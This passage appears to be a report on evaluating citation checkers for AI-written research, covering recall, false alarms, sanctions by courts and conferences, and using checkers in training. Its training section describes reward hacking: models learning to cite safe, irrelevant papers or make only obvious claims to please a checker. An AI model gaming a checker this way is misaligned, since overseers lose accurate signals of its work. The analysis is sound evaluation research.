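A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily trust these reports too much. Fan and colleagues' test found somewhat lower support rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but a similar gap between them.

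More searching seemed to lower the support rate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support fully.

Other studies report very different rates. Rao and colleagues cite results from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of research tasks, in which the share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Hirsch and colleagues tested three openly available research systems on 20 tasks from the same benchmark and found support for 58.7% of the claims made by Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% of those by MS-Agent and 7.1% of those by TrajectoryKit.

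The systems differ, but so do the scoring rules. Hirsch and colleagues counted a sentence as a failure if it needed a citation and had none, while a test that looks only at cited claims ignores such sentences. In a larger run of AI-Q, sources fully supported 64.5% of the claims that needed a citation, but 87.6% of the citations supported their claims. Much of the shortfall therefore came from missing or incomplete citations. (Hirsch and colleagues call the first figure "citation recall", which is unrelated to a checker's recall.)

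They also traced where the errors began. In these systems, some agents search and take notes, and a main agent turns the notes into a report. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent. It often had a sound source but did not cite it, or relied on a note without a citation. About three in ten of its errors were claims its notes did not support. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, repeatedly attached invented statistics to sources that did not contain them.

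Telling AI-Q's main agent not to use uncited information raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain some or all of the improvement.

Li, Xie and colleagues tested a correction step on 72 legal research tasks. They scored each citation for existence, fidelity and applicability and multiplied the scores, so a zero on any one made the total zero. Reports from a system that could search statutes and cases averaged 0.743. The average rose to 0.813 when a model revised the reports using feedback on which sources did not exist, and to 0.888 when the feedback also covered fidelity and applicability. The revised reports offered less legal evidence because the model had removed some citations. The same scoring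 system supplied the feedback and graded the result, so the scores may also overstate how much the citations improved for a lawyer.

### How well automatic judges agree with experts

Nearly all these support rates depend on a language model's verdict. Hirsch and colleagues compared their method with human labels for 50 sentences from AI-Q, using six categories, including "no issues" and "insufficient citations". The method matched the final human label 76% of the time.

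Some matches would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The method's kappa was 0.62, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human annotators working independently reached 0.71, so they also disagreed about some of these sentences.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with experts who assessed the same claims in computer science reports. The judge and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported and 75% of the time on individual citations. The judge was usually more lenient, which can inflate the reported support rate. If 60 of 100 claims are actually supported, and a judge passes those 60 and a quarter of the other 40, the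 reported rate will be 70%.

In an earlier round, experts agreed with the judge less often on subjects they knew better. The experts and the judge each scored how well pairs of reports supported their claims. They agreed on how the two reports compared in 63.3% of 60 pairs when the questions were near the experts' fields, and in 53.3% of 75 pairs when the experts had written the questions about subjects they knew very well. Both samples were small. Hwang and colleagues suggest that specialists have more exact expectations of how much evidence a claim needs.

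The experts in this study read the excerpts that the research systems had supplied as evidence, but may not have read the full sources. An excerpt can omit a sentence that limits a finding or attributes a statement to someone else. If an expert and a judge both read only the excerpt, they could agree that the source supports a claim when it does not.

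## Measuring what a citation checker misses

A person can look up the citations that a checker flags, but the bad citations it passes look the same as the good ones. To measure recall, a tester needs a set of citations whose errors someone has already found. Badalova and Mayr built a small set by checking 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand. They found problems in 33 and judged the rest sound, then ran five openly available tools on the set.

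### Five tools and 104 references

One of the tools was CheckIfExist, whose developer had published no accuracy figures. Hallucinator and RefChecker search more databases, and RefChecker also uses a language model to search the web for references that look suspicious. HalluCiteChecker relies on local copies of only three databases. HalRef is designed for papers in the page layout of computational linguistics conferences.

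Badalova and Mayr give the counts, from which the rates and their 95% confidence intervals follow.

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Recall | Good references flagged, of 71 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% (85–99%) | 36 | 51% (39–62%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% (80–98%) | 34 | 48% (37–59%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% (73–95%) | 28 | 39% (29–51%) |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% (56–85%) | 53 | 75% (63–83%) |
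| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% (38–70%) | 20 | 28% (19–40%) |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler methods when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of references tested, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For RefChecker's recall, p is 32/33 and n is 33.

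RefChecker caught one more bad reference than CheckIfExist, which is far too small a difference to rank them. The test does show that RefChecker has higher recall than HalluCiteChecker. HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones, so its flags were not useful on this set. The layout HalRef expects may be part of the reason.

The Wilson intervals understate the uncertainty because the formula assumes that the references are independent, but 26 of the 33 bad ones came from one document. A tool that misreads that document's reference style may get many of them wrong for the same reason.

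Badalova and Mayr also defined a bad reference broadly, to include wrong authors, faulty DOIs and inconsistent publication status. A tool built to find invented papers would be right to pass a real paper with an outdated status, but this test would count that as a miss.

### The same rates in 10,000 references

In this test, 47% of RefChecker's flags were correct (32 of 68). That figure depends on the share of references that are bad, which was almost a third in this test. In a collection of 10,000 references of which 100 are bad, a checker with 97% recall and a 51% false-alarm rate would flag 97 of the bad references and about 5,000 good ones.

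| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 97 | 5,049 | 2% |
| 1% | 97 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 10 | 91% |

If a person needs five minutes to look up each flag, the flags in the first row take about 430 hours to check and those in the second take about 16. The checker finds the same 97 bad references in both rows.

Seventy-one good references are far too few to show that a checker has a false-alarm rate of 1%, let alone 0.1%. If a test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of good references tested (the rule of three). A checker would have to process about 3,000 good references without a false alarm to show that its rate is below 0.1%.

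### Where the known errors come from

Planting errors is the easiest way to get a complete list of them. The tester alters some correct citations and keeps a record of the changes, as the Princeton team did for most of its benchmark. But natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

Shi and colleagues ran the same models and tools on planted fabrications and on fabrications from real manuscripts. Recall fell from 99% to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 67% to 20% for Mixtral, an older open model. It stayed at 72% for GPTZero, a commercial checker, and at 75% for Gemini 3 Pro. They present GPTZero's matching results as evidence that their planted errors are realistic. GPTZero's two recall rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points, although chance alone would usually produce a gap of one or two points, so the comparison is worth repeating. It also covers only fabrications. On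 good references, GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% in the planted set to 47% in real manuscripts.

Planted errors can also have features that make them easy to detect. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) trained a small model to tell correct citations of Ukrainian statutes from altered ones, which it did successfully 99.7% of the time. Some of the altered citations had article numbers between 9000 and 9999, while the Civil Code, for example, ends at article 1308. The model could recognise these without knowing any law, and Ovcharov warns that the score makes the task look harder than it was.

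A list of errors found by courts or reviewers contains real errors, but only those that somebody noticed. *Hallucination Detector* tests a checker of the same name on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The checker classified 66 as likely fabrications and another 28 as partial matches, so its recall was 66%, or 94% if partial matches count as flags. The set contained no good references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

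GPTZero's software found these 100 references, and its staff then confirmed them. The software missed 28% of the fabrications in Shi and colleagues' tests, so the NeurIPS set probably lacks many of the kinds that are hard for software to detect. Even so, the six fabrications that Hallucination Detector passed show a weakness in its scoring. All six had titles almost identical to those of real papers. For two of them, the program could not extract any authors and used the title score instead, so it never checked the authors, the part most likely to be false.

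A team can also examine suspicious references by hand. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, started with 113,588 references from papers on computing education. Software and a first manual review reduced these to 464 candidates, of which only 30 were fabricated. Many mismatches came from errors in the reference database. Of 828 references with apparent author mismatches, 229 were correct in the published PDF but garbled in the publisher's records.

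The 30 are a lower bound. The software found no matching record in the publisher's library for 73,968 references, but Denny and colleagues followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue. They would have missed an invented paper attributed to a medical journal, for example.

Of the 30 fabrications, 17 had a real title with at least some invented authors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references in survey papers on AI, a rate of 0.14%. Its software accepted 8,645 of the references because their title or identifier matched a record, without comparing author names. The rate is probably too low, because the software would have accepted a real title with false authors.

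Pooling the findings of several checkers gives a longer list, and a person can then confirm each item, as Hellyer did with three legal citators. But an error that every checker missed is left out of the total, which makes each checker's recall look higher than it is.

### Estimating what every checker missed

The overlap between two checkers gives some information about the errors that both missed. Say that checker A finds 60 bad citations in a collection and checker B finds 50, and that 40 of these are the same. A has found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If A does equally well on the citations B missed, then A's 60 are 80% of the total, which must be 75. In general,

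total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) attributes this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it in 1975 for two people proofreading the same text. Klazar proves that it is usually close to the truth when the text has many errors and the proofreaders work independently. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

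In the example, A and B together found 70 different bad citations out of an estimated 75, leaving about five that neither found. A's recall is 80% of the estimated total, but would be 86% if only the 70 found were counted.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that A is equally likely to catch an error whether or not B catches it. Citation checkers are unlikely to meet this condition, because they search many of the same databases and often use similar rules. If the collection also contained 25 references with real titles and invented authors, and both checkers compared only titles, neither would find any of the 25. The counts of 60, 50 and 40 would stay the same and the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 100 and A's recall would be only 60%.

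The estimate is also too low when two checkers share only a partial blind spot. If each catches 90% of 50 easy errors and 30% of 50 hard ones, each finds 60. Even if their successes are independent within each group, about 45 of the errors they find will be the same, because both do well on the easy ones. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, although there are 100 errors.

Poor record-keeping, by contrast, makes the estimate too high, because a tester who doesn't notice that two flags refer to the same citation undercounts the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where misreading an animal's DNA creates a record of a "ghost" animal that is never caught again. Unconfirmed false alarms have a similar effect, so a person should confirm the flags before the tester applies the formula.

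Public health researchers use capture-recapture to count unreported cases, and they have ways of dealing with dependence between sources. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merges two official death registers that depended heavily on each other and compares the result with church records. By the same reasoning, two checkers that search the same database should count as one. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers cannot tell from two alone whether they depend on each other.

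A third checker doesn't help with errors that all three miss. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-source version against known totals. An AI agent worked through support tickets while three logs recorded its actions. Theodoro simulated the loss of log entries and estimated how many actions there had been. When the logs lost entries independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro made losses a fifth more likely for actions that one of the logs could not record, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so a tester who looked only at the output would have had no warning.

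A capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a rough lower limit on the number of citation errors, provided that people have confirmed the flags and correctly matched them between the two sources. The estimate is more informative when the sources work differently, such as a database search and a librarian reading the cited works.

### A baseline from before ChatGPT

Researchers can estimate how many references are invented without identifying which ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, published in May 2026, does this for papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, four large archives that together cover most fields of research. It estimates that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

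After an initial search by title, the study used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, which left 2.33% of references unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced this to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar resolved some of the rest. The study treats the stable unmatched share from before ChatGPT as the method's normal error rate and counts any later excess as invented:

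invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references.

If 1.0% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% do now, a collection of a million references contains about 4,000 invented ones. We can't tell from this calculation which of the 14,000 unmatched references are invented.

In August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central were invented, or about 12,700 references across the four. The data end in August, so the total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued until December.

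Subtracting the baseline removes the method's ordinary errors only if their rate hasn't changed. If researchers now cite more technical reports, software or very recent preprints, more real references will fail to match and the estimate will be too high. The unmatched share rose most in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, which supports the estimate, although the correlation is moderate (r = 0.44).

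Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It looks only for titles that don't exist, so it misses a real title with invented authors. The study describes such references as relatively minor, but they made up more than half of the fabrications that Denny and colleagues confirmed. The method also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. The study found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because papers cite them, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it.

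The 0.27% rate for PubMed Central is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The *Lancet* audit, which covered the same archive, found far fewer, with only one in 458 papers from 2025 containing any. Much of the difference probably comes from which references each study checked. According to Badalova and Mayr, the *Lancet* audit began with 125.6 million references and checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier. A completely invented paper usually has no identifier, so many fabrications were probably among the 28.5 million it left out. Some of the references counted in the 0.27% may also be real works that the databases lack.

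### A test protocol

A test of a citation checker should report recall separately for each type of error, because overall recall depends on the mix of errors in the test. GPT-5 caught every invented case in the Princeton benchmark but only 18.2% of the wrong pinpoints. Its combined recall on those two types would be 84% if four in five errors were invented cases, and 35% if those proportions were reversed. Measuring recall to within five percentage points takes about 140 examples of each type if the true recall is around 90%.

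A test should report a separate false-alarm rate for real sources that are missing from the checker's database. Ovcharov put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four models and checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in an index of court decisions. With an index of about 467,000 citation records, 15–21% of the citations seemed to be invented. Ten weeks later, when the index had grown to 331 million records, the figure for the same answers was 0.1–1.1%. Ovcharov had also looked up 54 citations from a fifth system that were missing from the smaller index, and all of them were real.

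The larger index still lacked four of the cited articles. Two had impossible numbers, such as article 393 of a code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no court in the index had cited, and Ovcharov could not determine whether the fourth was invented or repealed. A routine update overwrote the smaller index, so nobody can repeat the first measurement. A tester should save a dated copy of the database, or at least of the search results.

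A tester can evaluate status checks using documents dated before and after a source's status changes. For example, two copies of a brief, one dated May 2024 and the other July 2024, might rely on *Chevron* for the rule that judges defer to agencies. *Loper Bright* came out between those dates, so a checker asked to apply the law as of each copy's date should pass the first and flag the second. A version that cites *Chevron* only for its Clean Air Act holding should pass on both dates. For retractions, the tester can run the checker daily after a notice appears and count the days until it flags the paper. Some of the changes should be more recent than the model's training data, so that the model cannot rely on what it learned in training.

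A severity weight keeps many small successes from hiding a serious failure. Average Severity Error does something similar for treatment labels. Suppose a test contains 20 wrong page numbers, each weighted 1, and 10 overruled cases, each weighted 5. A checker that catches all the wrong page numbers but only half of the overruled cases has a recall of 25/30, or 83%. Its weighted recall is (20 + 25)/(20 + 50), or 64%. The tester should set the weights before seeing any results, and report false alarms separately.

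Checkers that use language models can give different answers to the same question, so the test should include several runs. *Hallucination Detector* warns that its counts describe a typical run and may change in the next. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports recall both for single runs and for three runs combined, counting an error as caught if any run flagged it. Three runs that each catch 70% of the errors will together catch 97% if their misses are independent, but still only 70% if they all miss the same errors. Combining runs also adds false alarms, and a rate of 5% per run can become 14% over three runs.

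A single run can be misleading. The target in Theodoro's study was for the interval to contain the true number in at least 90% of trials. It did so in 94.0% of trials with one set of random draws, but in only 89.3% over 30 new sets.

Tests should also give the checker complete documents in the format its users will have. Short excerpts hide extraction failures and the mistakes that agents make during long checks. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* read its references from PDFs and extracted none from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained nine of the 13 fabrications that the second version found. A bad citation that the software never extracts should count as a miss, even though the checker gave no verdict on it.

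Errors that get past every stage of the checking process are the hardest to measure, and the only direct way to measure them is to have a person check a random sample of the citations that passed. The sample has to be random so that its errors do not depend on what the software finds suspicious. It also has to be large. If a checker flags 200 of 10,000 citations and people confirm that 90 are bad, 9,800 citations have passed. A reader who checks 300 of these against their sources and finds no errors has shown only that the error rate among the 9,800 is probably below 1%. The checker could still have missed as many as 98 errors, so its recall could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. To show that it missed no more than about ten, the reader would have to check roughly 2,900 citations and find no errors.

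*PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of errors in the numbers that AI agents put into research papers, reports a check of this kind. People recomputed 122 numbers and found 16 errors. None of the errors were among the 76 numbers that had passed both an automatic recalculation and an audit by language models. This result is encouraging, but by the rule of three, up to about 4% of such numbers could still be wrong.

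Reading more of the doubtful items makes the work more efficient, as long as the calculation corrects for it. In the cardiology study, experts read 100 claims that the checker had accepted. Eleven were claims that automated judges had disputed, and the other 89 were a random sample of the rest. Disputed claims made up only 11 of every 300 accepted claims, so the study estimated the miss rate as

(289/300) × error rate in the random sample + (11/300) × error rate among the disputed claims.

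Treating all 100 as one sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold, because it would have given the disputed claims three times their proper weight.

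## Using citation checks to oversee research written by models

A check can run while the model is writing, before the author or publisher releases the text, or after a court, journal or reader receives it. The timing affects who does the work and who is harmed by the checker's mistakes.

| When | Who runs the check | What a flag triggers | Who bears the cost of a missed error | Who bears the cost of a false alarm |
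|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the model writes | The developer of the research tool | The software drops the citation or the model rewrites the passage | Everyone who later relies on the text | The user, who loses a sound source and may never know |
| Before release | The author, employer or publisher | A person looks up the source | The recipient, and the author if someone finds the error | The author, who spends a few minutes on it |
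| On receipt | The court, opposing lawyer, journal or reader | A question, a rejection or a penalty | Readers who rely on the text | The accused author and the staff who investigate |

### Checks while the model writes

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind retrieve papers first and then have a model write an answer from them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a check that several of these tools appear to use. The software labels the retrieved records R1, R2 and so on, and the model attaches a label to each statement. A script then compares the labels with the list of retrieved records, so the result does not depend on the model following instructions. If a label is not on the list, the model has to rewrite the passage.

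Tay ran 50 references from each of the two tools through a separate checker. The checker matched 93 of them, 14 with small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven. Tay looked up the seven and found that all were real works, some with a missing DOI or a damaged title. With no fabrications in 100 references, the true fabrication rate for these tools is probably below 3%.

The script confirms only that the software retrieved the record. A model can attach R1 to a fact it took from R2, or overstate R1's findings. A fabricated paper in the index would also pass.

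### One memo, three checks

Suppose a research firm uses an AI agent to write a memo on public health law for a charity. The draft cites six sources. Suppose also that no later court has overruled or limited *Watson*.

| Source and the claim it is cited for | Exists? | Still valid? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graham v. Nyquist*, for a limit on agency powers | Fail | – | – |
| *Chevron*, for the rule that judges defer to agencies | Pass | Fail | Pass |
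| Wakefield's 1998 paper, as evidence of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| *Watson*, for a statutory duty to summon medical care | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| An unpublished decision with only a Westlaw number | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| *Loper Bright*, for the rule that judges decide what a statute means | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The script catches *Graham* while the agent is writing, because no retrieved record matches it. It misses the other five. The agent found the unpublished decision mentioned in another opinion and attached that opinion's label, which is on the list.

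Before releasing the memo, the firm runs a checker that can access a citator, retraction records and the text of published opinions. The checker flags *Chevron*, Wakefield and *Watson*. An editor replaces *Chevron* with *Loper Bright* and rewrites the sentence, deletes the claim about autism, and corrects the description of *Watson*. The firm has no Westlaw subscription, so it marks the unpublished decision "not checked" and sends the memo out.

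The charity's lawyer does have Westlaw. She finds that the decision is real but concerns a different statute, so the verdict changes from undetermined to fail. If the firm had shown the citation as passed, she might not have looked.

The firm should also run the checks again after the editor makes changes. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief after someone caught them citing fake cases. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

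### How conferences and archives act on flags

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading language technology conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers, half of them from one conference, EMNLP 2025.

In 2026 the chairs of the main ACL conference ran an automated check on the final versions of papers they had already accepted. Senior members of the programme committee then looked up every flagged reference and confirmed that more than 100 papers cited literature that does not exist. The chairs rejected all of these papers, although they knew some authors might have booked travel. Authors who still want to publish must resubmit through the normal process. ACL treats a fabricated reference as a breach of its ethics policy whether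 a person or a model wrote it.

ACL did not publish how many flags its automated system raised or how many its experts cleared, so the system's precision is unknown. The experts may have cleared a great many flags. David Jurgens, one of the four chairs, released HalRef, which flagged most of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. But ACL has not named the system it used, and HalRef may do better on ACL papers.

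Other conferences have similar penalties. ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejects papers with hallucinated references without further review and regards such references as a violation of its code of ethics. EMNLP has arranged for GPTZero to screen every reference in every submission, and senior committee members verify the flags. A single bad reference can lead to rejection and make all the authors ineligible for the 2026 and 2027 conferences. GPTZero says the penalty can apply to any "unverifiable" reference. A committee that treats an undetermined verdict as a fail will punish some authors for gaps in the databases.

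The preprint archive arXiv already held each author responsible for everything in a paper, including incorrect references, when Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban in May 2026. The ban applies to authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

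Before arXiv imposes the ban, a moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, according to The Next Web. The archive's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and that readers can file complaints about papers it missed. He said the peer-review condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three accepted papers. All co-authors normally share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend thousands of people because one member of a large physics collaboration posted a bad paper. arXiv would instead leave the main penalty to the collaboration.

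These penalties probably concentrate on fabricated references because fabrication is easy to prove. Citing a real paper for a claim it does not support can mislead readers more, but an author can usually argue about the interpretation. Authors who fear a ban therefore have a stronger reason to check that their sources exist than to read them.

The volume of papers also limits what moderators can do. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv began to limit how often each author can submit, partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools. Sigurðsson said that testing and deploying new tools is the hard part, because they go out of date quickly as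 models and users change. The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reflects doubts about policing the ban.

Correction after publication is less predictable. Springer Nature retracted a machine learning book after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and retracted an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. It is harder to decide what to do in less extreme cases, such as a paper with one fabricated reference among fifty. When a checker found fabricated references in at least 53 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025, the conference's board said it was monitoring developments, which left it unclear what would happen to the papers.

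Later authors can copy a hallucinated reference from an uncorrected paper, even if the reference has no bearing on that paper's conclusions. Some researchers think such references matter little. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague who compared them to typos that leave a paper's conclusions unchanged, which may be true of a reference that only fills out an introduction.

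### Court rules and sanctions

American courts could punish fabricated citations before they had any rules about AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a court document promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. An order from the District of Colorado quotes an earlier decision's statement that Rule 11 applies to the use of AI. The rule also covers outdated sources, because a claim that rests only on an overruled case has no support in existing law.

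Many judges added their own requirements. A federal judge in Colorado issued a *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* that requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. If they used AI, they must certify that a person reviewed the text and that the cited authorities exist. National Law Review counted at least 300 judges with AI orders or local rules, but noted that filings with hallucinations had still increased dramatically over two years. It considers the orders redundant because Rule 11 already imposes the duty.

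In 2026 several court systems adopted uniform rules.

| Court | In force | What the filer must do | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York state courts | 1 June 2026 | Verify that the filing contains no fabricated material; no need to disclose AI use | – |
| Florida state courts | 15 June 2026 | Represent that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Reprimand, contempt, costs, striking the document or dismissal |
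| Connecticut state courts | Announced in June 2026 | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI | Sanctions that can end the case |
| Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court | 1 January 2027 | Certify that a person verified all authorities and quotations | Losing the affected argument, striking the document, losing the appeal, or paying money |

The New York entry follows LexBlog (2026), and the Connecticut entry follows Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) order replaced varying local requirements and barred lower courts from demanding disclosure of AI use. Florida judges must give the signer notice and a hearing before they impose a sanction. The Tenth Circuit published its new rules on 20 November, and Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human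 fact-check rule*, calls the AI requirement unprecedented. Lawyers can use software to find problems early, but under that requirement a person must still verify every authority, even if a citation checker finds no problems.

Judges' responses to bad citations have varied widely. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit ordered the appellant to supply copies of eleven cases or explain how nonexistent ones had got into her brief. She also had to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. She answered more than two weeks late. The court ruled against her on the merits and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction. In March 2026 the same court gave another litigant only a warning for apparent misuse of AI.

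Courts have made lawyers pay for the work their fake citations caused others. A lawyer named Amarsingh told the Tenth Circuit that she had assumed ChatGPT's output was accurate. The judges appreciated her honesty but ordered her to pay Frontier Airlines $1,000 for the cost of answering the fake citations, and sent their order to the regulators who license her, Colorado Politics (2026) reported. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

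Dividing responsibility within a legal team is harder. A Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

The number of known cases may now be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer cases this year and credits greater awareness and better models. The database records only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so a decline could also mean that judges mention it less often. In Britain, a tracker kept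 by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### False accusations

If a single bad reference brings a penalty, even a low false-alarm rate is dangerous. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of good references, and its mistakes are independent, a paper with 50 good references has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. At arXiv's September volume, that would falsely flag roughly 16,000 sound papers in a month. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance for each paper falls to about 5%.

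Researchers have published software errors as evidence of invented references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0% of references in a set of AI survey papers were "phantoms", and attributed about a fifth of those (3.7% of all references) to invented references or identifiers. The second version withdrew both figures and confirmed a rate of only 0.14%. The software had joined identifiers to the words that followed them, removed the spaces from titles, and read pieces of tables as references.

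Denny and colleagues also found only 30 fabrications among their 464 candidates. The 30 appeared in 14 papers, and 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference contained at least one. A committee that rejected papers on the basis of the 464 candidates would have accused many innocent authors, but ignoring the candidates would have meant publishing the fabrications.

The order in *Moore* suggests a fair procedure for conferences and archives. The court named the cases it doubted and gave the appellant a chance to produce them. Conferences and archives could likewise name the citations they doubt and ask for copies of the sources before they reject a paper or ban its authors. An author who cites an obscure but genuine source could then settle the dispute by sending a copy, even if the source is missing from the databases. This takes longer than rejecting a paper on a flag alone, but it leaves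 the work of finding an obscure source to the author, who is most likely to have it.

### Citation checks as a training signal

A developer can also use a citation checker to train the model that writes the research. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker can supply part of the score.

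The size of the penalty for a fabrication determines when guessing pays. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct citation, 0 for leaving it out, and loses k points for a fabricated one. If the citation has a probability p of being correct, the expected score is

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). With no penalty (k = 0), the model gains by guessing however unlikely it is to be right. With k = 3, it should cite only when it is more than 75% sure. Such a penalty would reduce the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

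A model rewarded only for citing papers that exist could cite famous papers that have little to do with its claims. Also checking whether the citations support the claims helps, but the model can still score well by making only safe, obvious claims. For example, a report that answers a difficult question with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 80%, while a report of ten textbook facts, all supported, scores 100% without answering the question.

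Li, Xie and colleagues saw a mild form of this without retraining a model. When the model revised its legal research reports using feedback from a citation scorer, the scores rose but the reports contained less legal evidence. Some of the deleted citations were presumably bad, so the loss may have been worthwhile, but we can't tell from the score alone.

Undetermined verdicts create another problem in training. Counting them as failures teaches the model to avoid books, unpublished decisions and sources in other languages, even when they are the best evidence, while counting them as successes teaches it to prefer sources that nobody can check. Giving no reward or penalty would be more neutral, provided that people regularly look up a sample of these sources.

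Developers should also score the answer itself, including whether it uses the most important evidence. They should evaluate the trained model with people and a checker that was not used in training. If the training checker's score rises from 70% to 95% but the share of citations that human readers judge sound rises only from 65% to 67%, the model has mostly learned what the checker accepts.

### Over-reliance, shared errors and omitted sources

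When a citation checker finds no problem, readers may stop checking for themselves. Suppose a research report has four fabricated citations and six that misdescribe real sources. A careful reader without software finds seven of the ten. A reader who relies on software that only checks whether sources exist finds the four fabrications and misses the other six, so this reader is worse off even though the software made no errors.

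Many people already check very little. Tay cites a 2026 study, GhostCite, in which 41.5% of 97 surveyed researchers copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the Eastern District of Oklahoma found fabricated or erroneous citations across eleven filings that had been "trusted, but never verified". Even a limited checker is an improvement for people who would not have checked anything, but it is more dangerous for careful readers who check less because they have it.

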